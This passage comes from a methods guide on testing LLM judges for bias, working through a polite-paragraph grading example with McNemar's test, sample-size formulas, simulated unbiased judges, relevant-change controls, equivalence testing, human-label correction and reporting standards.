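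The most accurate judges may share the most errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their error correlation was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies did not help much, since pairs of strong judges from different companies shared errors about as often as pairs of Gemini models did.

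Part of this correlation could come from wrong reference labels in the benchmark. If 5% of the labels are wrong, three perfect judges will all appear to err on the same 5% of items, and their errors will have a correlation of 1. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels at random barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made many errors of their own. When judges are 92% accurate, a few wrong labels affect the correlation much more.

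Strong and weak judges shared few errors. Adding five small open-weight judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three strong judges from different companies reached 93.3% without the others, so more independence does not guarantee a more accurate verdict. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that groups of different models were less biased than single judges when rating sentiment and toxicity, and that using more than three models reduced bias only a little further.

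Shared errors also make weak evidence look strong. If ten judges compare two systems on 100 questions, they produce 1,000 votes, but shared errors mean those votes are not independent. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 questions to compare two ways of testing for a difference. On one category of questions, they found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, and in 52% when they counted each question once.

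## How to design and run a test

Many of the faults described so far, such as the uncertain case order in the parole study, are much easier to prevent than to correct. A tester should therefore make most design decisions before calling the judge.

Suppose an online course uses an LLM judge to pass or fail students' short answers. Some students end with a polite paragraph that adds nothing to the answer: "Thank you for taking the time to read this. I hope my answer is clear." The tester wants to know whether this paragraph changes the judge's verdicts.

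### One standard and one change

The tester first writes down the standard for grading. In this example, an answer passes if it names the correct cause of an event and gives one valid reason, so thanking the reader should not affect the grade.

Each answer then needs two versions that differ only in the paragraph. The prompt, rubric and judge's settings must stay the same, because even a small difference can spoil a test. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that make clinical decisions about invented patients. After a refusal in their pilot, they reissued one prompt with extra wording, but only for the unmodified cases. They had to discard two results that had looked like demographic bias, because the prompts differed as well as the patients.

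The polite paragraph also makes the answer longer, so a third version with a neutral paragraph of the same length would show whether politeness or length matters. Lukassen and colleagues used a similar control. They told eight typed decision models that one assistant was, for example, female or a refugee. These notes changed no more verdicts than a note calling the assistant a software engineer, so the effect came from adding any note.

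People should then confirm that both versions meet the standard equally well, preferably without knowing what the test is about. This check is quick for a fixed paragraph, and it is essential when a model rewrites each answer. Lukassen and colleagues had a model rewrite answers in emotional tones, and one rewrite began "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Rewriting the better answer in this way cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Nobody checked whether the rewrites were also less clear, so it is uncertain how much of the drop was bias.

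The sample should include both answers that the judge passes and answers that it fails, because a penalty for the paragraph can't change the verdict on an answer the judge had already failed. In the same study, padding the worse of two answers had little effect on the five language-model judges from 2026, but padding the better one biased all five.

### McNemar's test and the number of items

The tester next chooses the analysis. Suppose the judge assesses 590 answers in both versions, with these results:

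| | Pass with paragraph | Fail with paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass without paragraph** | 371 | 24 |
| **Fail without paragraph** | 47 | 148 |

The verdict changed on 71 answers (12%), and the pass rate rose by 23 answers (3.9 percentage points). McNemar's test ignores the 519 unchanged verdicts and compares the changes in the two directions. If the paragraph had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

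(47 − 24)² / (47 + 24) = 7.45

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time, so the paragraph probably does help.

Random variation in the judge causes about as many flips in one direction as in the other, so McNemar's test, unlike the flip rate, needs no baseline correction. But it can miss effects that cancel out, for example if the paragraph helps weak answers and harms strong ones.

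The number of items needed depends on *D*, the share of verdicts that change for any reason, and *d*, the smallest net shift that matters:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *D* / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, or the chance of detecting a shift of size *d* if it exists, at 80%. If a pilot suggests that 12% of verdicts will change and the tester wants to detect a shift of 4 percentage points, *n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.12 / 0.04² ≈ 590 items. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many items.

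Judging the same answers in both versions substantially reduces the number of items needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared sample sizes for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. At the median, a formula that treated the two sets of results as separate samples required 2.15 times as many items as McNemar's test.

Before seeing any verdicts, the tester should decide on the test, the number of items, the rules for excluding answers and the smallest effect that matters. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to try several analyses and report the most striking. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. Lukassen and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests. They set the smallest effect of interest at 5 points and, because that threshold is a judgment call, also reported results for 2 and 10.

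### Simulating an unbiased judge

Before running the full test, the tester can check the planned analysis on a simulated judge that the paragraph does not affect, much as Glöckner simulated a fair parole judge. The tester estimates each answer's chance of passing from a few pilot runs, then uses that same chance to draw random verdicts for both versions. In 1,000 repetitions at the 5% level, a sound analysis should produce a significant effect about 50 times or slightly less often. A count of 200 would mean the planned analysis is faulty.

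Suppose the judge passes each of 100 close answers in 70% of runs. In the first run, it passes 70. In a second run, about 21 of those 70 fail, and about 21 of the 30 earlier failures pass. A tester who retested only the answers that passed at first would see about 21 changes to "fail" and none to "pass", and might conclude that the paragraph does harm. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a bias rate with a similar weakness, because it counts only judgments that were correct at first. The paper also applies McNemar's test to changes in both directions, which avoids the problem.

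The simulation would also catch the less obvious mistake of taking a majority vote of five runs for the original answers but running the polite versions only once. For the same close answers, the majority vote passes 84% and the single run passes 70%, so an unbiased judge would appear to penalise politeness by 14 percentage points.

The simulation should allow for uncertainty about each answer's chance of passing, since an answer that passes ten times in a row may still fail occasionally. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated their agent's random variation twice, first with the observed rates and then with rates drawn from the range compatible with the data. The expected disagreement was 4.8% in the first simulation and 5.5% in the second.

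Testers can also simulate judges with known biases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates judges that shift every group's scores equally and judges that favour one group. Tests that used human labels to correct the scores kept false positives close to the intended 5%.

### Running the two versions

The tester sends each answer in a separate call and mixes the two versions in random order. If all the original answers went first, a change to the provider's model or servers partway through could look like an effect of the paragraph. In a pairwise test, each pair should also appear in both orders.

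Both versions need at least two identical runs to establish the baseline flip rate. Rerunning only the originals can hide an effect. Suppose an answer passes 80% of the time without the paragraph and 95% with it:

- Two runs without the paragraph differ 32% of the time.
- Two runs with the paragraph differ 9.5% of the time.
- One run of each version differs 23% of the time.

Compared with the baseline for the originals alone, the paragraph seems to make verdicts 9 points more stable. But verdicts change 2.25 points more often than the average of the two baselines (20.75%). Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the baseline for both versions, and separately for each type of decision. In their main model, the baseline ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs.

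The first run of each version can supply the data for McNemar's test, and the additional runs can supply the baseline. Five runs of 590 answers provide only 590 independent items. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, reduces repeated runs to one majority verdict per note. It also keeps all the notes from one consultation together when it estimates uncertainty. The course should likewise keep each student's answers together.

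The tester can look for effects that cancel out with a permutation test like that of Lukassen and colleagues. A computer repeatedly shuffles the data by randomly reassigning, for each item, which verdict counts as the repeat and which as the changed version. It recalculates the excess over the baseline after each shuffle. If the real excess is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the change affected verdicts in some direction.

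### A change the judge should notice

The second control detects a judge that passes everything by making a relevant change, such as removing the valid reason from 100 answers that deserve to pass. A good judge should fail nearly all of the edited answers.

Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, tested this on a large scale with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They gave the model 20 examples from a dataset and had it label new cases, for instance assigning a flower to a species from its measurements. They degraded the data in steps, adding random errors to the numbers in tables and removing or misspelling words in texts. They ran each noise level five times, fitted a straight line to the model's performance and tested whether the line sloped downwards.

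| Task | Significant decline |
|---|---|
| Classifying rows of a table | 49 of 138 datasets (36%) |
| Predicting a number from a table | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Classifying the sentiment of a text | 4 of 4 |

Khomiakov and Frellsen treat the lack of a decline as a warning that the model may be relying on shortcuts or memorised associations. That may be right for some datasets, but there are less worrying explanations. A model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, and accuracy on clean data tended to be lower for the datasets without a decline (a median of 62% against 69%, though the difference could be chance). The researchers also left non-numerical columns intact, so the model could still use those.

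On the other hand, 49 may be too high. The researchers tried two kinds of random error and counted a dataset if either produced a significant decline, which gives an unaffected dataset almost a 10% chance of being counted. Only 32 of the 138 datasets showed a significant decline under both.

The study gives good reason to run a relevant-change control before trusting a judge. If the control fails, the tester should check that people notice the change and that the judge did well enough on the original material that its performance could fall.

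The two controls also have to be run together, because a change to the prompt can improve results on one and worsen them on the other. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 32B pairs of answers that met the same number of requirements. A stricter prompt reduced its unwarranted preferences from 26% to zero. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the stricter prompt reduced correct choices from 94% to 50%, mostly because the judge declared ties.

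Auditors should also report results by type of error. In a larger test, a judge passed the study's overall threshold for choosing the better answer, but under the strict prompt it chose the better answer on only 58 of 154 items about following precise instructions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that judges often overlook what is missing from a clinical note, so the control should include omissions as well as false statements.

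### When the test finds no effect

If the paragraph moves 36 answers to "pass" and 35 to "fail", McNemar's test finds no significant difference, but this doesn't prove that there is no effect. Soumik, whose tests used 400 pairs, tells readers to interpret such results as "no evidence of effect at n=400".

An equivalence test shows whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The tester calculates a 90% interval for the net shift and checks that it lies entirely between −4 and +4 points. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. Here the standard error is √(0.12/590), or 1.4 points, so the interval runs from about −2.2 to +2.5. The tester can conclude that any average effect is smaller than 4 points.

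The number of items determines whether that conclusion is possible. If 12% of verdicts change:

| Items | Shift detectable with 80% power | 90% interval if the observed shift is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.9 points | ±4.7 points |
| 590 | 4.0 points | ±2.3 points |
| 2,360 | 2.0 points | ±1.2 points |

A test with 150 items could not rule out a 4-point effect, even if the results split exactly evenly. A tester who expects no effect needs about 640 items for an 80% chance of ruling out a 4-point effect.

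Lukassen and colleagues apply a similar rule to the excess over the baseline. They call a judge biased if the whole 95% interval lies above 5 points and unbiased if all of it lies below, and otherwise call the result unclear. Solar Decide had three confirmed biases, the fewest of the eight typed decision models, but seven of its twelve tests were unclear because it changed about one verdict in ten on identical input. Without the "unclear" category, its noise would have made it look like the fairest model.

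### From changed verdicts to consequences

On a leaderboard, an effect matters if it changes the ranking. Suppose four models have pass rates of 70%, 72%, 73% and 76%, and only the lowest adds polite paragraphs. If the paragraphs raise a model's pass rate by 4 points, the lowest model would score 66% without them and still be last. But if the model at 73% started adding them, it would rise to 77% and take first place. If every model added them, the ranking would probably stay the same. The tester can apply the measured shift to each model in turn and count the changes in rank.

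Some of those changes will involve models that the benchmark could not separate anyway. Ayyagari recommends treating neighbouring models as tied unless a test on the difference between their scores separates them. Checking whether their error bars overlap produces too many ties, because both models answered the same prompts and their scores tend to rise and fall together.

For an adjudicator, the net shift understates the harm, because opposite errors don't cancel for individual students. If 12% of verdicts change and the net shift is 4 points, the average size of the change in a student's chance of passing is between 4 and 12 points, or 40 to 120 changed outcomes per 1,000 students. Running each answer more times would narrow this range. The course should report the two directions separately, because failing a good answer and passing a bad one have different consequences.

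### Using some human labels

McNemar's test can show that the paragraph shifts verdicts, but not whether the judge was right with or without it. To check that, the tester needs human labels for only some of the answers.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address a related problem. A developer wants to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit, and has a few human labels and many verdicts from an imperfect judge. The method uses the human labels to estimate how often the judge flags bad answers (the true positive rate, TPR) and good ones (the false positive rate, FPR). It then converts the limit into the rate at which the judge would flag answers from a model exactly at that limit:

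adjusted limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit

Suppose the limit on a model's failure rate is 25%, and a lenient judge flags 60% of bad answers and 2% of good ones. The adjusted limit on the share of answers flagged is 0.02 + 0.58 × 0.25 = 16.5%. If the judge flags 20% of a model's answers, the model seems to meet the 25% limit, but its true failure rate is (0.20 − 0.02)/0.58, or 31%.

The two error rates are only estimates, so the method lowers the limit further. For example, a better judge might flag 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, the adjusted limit is 30%, but the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of its answers. If the error rates were known exactly, the cut-off would be about 29%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating these rates the "Oracle Gap".

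In this example, the 100 human labels cause about 98% of the uncertainty. By the method's formula, the 10,000 judge verdicts add only as much precision as about 30 more human labels would. With the lenient judge, the estimate is less precise than one from the 100 human labels alone. A large number of judge verdicts is therefore a poor substitute for human labels unless the judge is very accurate or the tester already knows its error rates well.

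The method also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both sets of answers. If people labelled only plain answers and the judge is lenient towards polite ones, the correction will be wrong for the polite ones.

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, averages the judge's verdicts and adds the average of the human label minus the judge label on the answers that have both. It often has more statistical power, but it does not separate the judge's missed failures from its false alarms, and a developer would want to know the rate of each when choosing a judge.

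### What to report

Three recent proposals cover different parts of a good report. One of them, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), contains a set of questions.

| Proposal | Intended for | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | Leaderboards | At least five reruns, scores from every run, ties between neighbours, judges from two model families |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Fairness audits of AI agents | Reruns of every version, a baseline for each type of decision, a test of direction, the settings used in practice |
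| Chehbouni and colleagues | Any use of LLM judges | Answers to 45 questions about purpose, criteria, set-up, validation and possible harm |

The first two are specific enough for another researcher to check, but they mostly concern consistency. The 45 questions are broader. They cover who the evaluation is for, what the criteria miss, whether anyone should be measuring the concept at all, and whether the tester has checked reliability, but they set no minimum number of reruns. None of the three specifically requires a simulated unbiased judge or a relevant-change control, so a tester should add both.

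Five reruns are enough to estimate an average over hundreds of items, but an adjudicator that relies on individual verdicts needs more runs on close cases.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend testing at the temperature the deployed system uses. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the judge's preference can reverse a close verdict every time, while at a higher temperature it would only slightly change the odds of each verdict.

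### Working with a small budget

The polite-paragraph test takes 590 × 2 × 2 = 2,360 calls, plus 100 for the relevant-change control. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues recorded for short comparisons, the test would cost less than $1 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and about $18 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Long documents would cost much more. Human checking can be the largest expense. If a model had rewritten every answer individually, two people checking each pair for a minute would need about 20 hours in total.

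The written standard, the fixed plan and the simulation require few or no extra calls, so testers have little reason to skip them. Testing one important factor with enough items is better than testing twelve with too few. When calls are limited, a second judge is the first thing to drop, provided the tester draws conclusions only about the judge that was tested.

Whether to keep the reruns depends on how the judge will be used. With 600 calls, a tester could judge 150 answers twice in each version and detect a net shift of about 8 points. Without reruns, the tester could use the same 600 calls to judge 300 answers and detect a shift of about 5.6 points. For a leaderboard, the second design is usually better, perhaps with reruns of a small random sample. For an adjudicator, the reruns are worth keeping because, even when the average shift is zero, they can reveal students whose results depend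 on chance.

The relevant-change control can be small. If the tester removes the only valid reason from each of 30 answers and the judge still passes 15 of them, the course should not use that judge, even if politeness has little effect on its grades.
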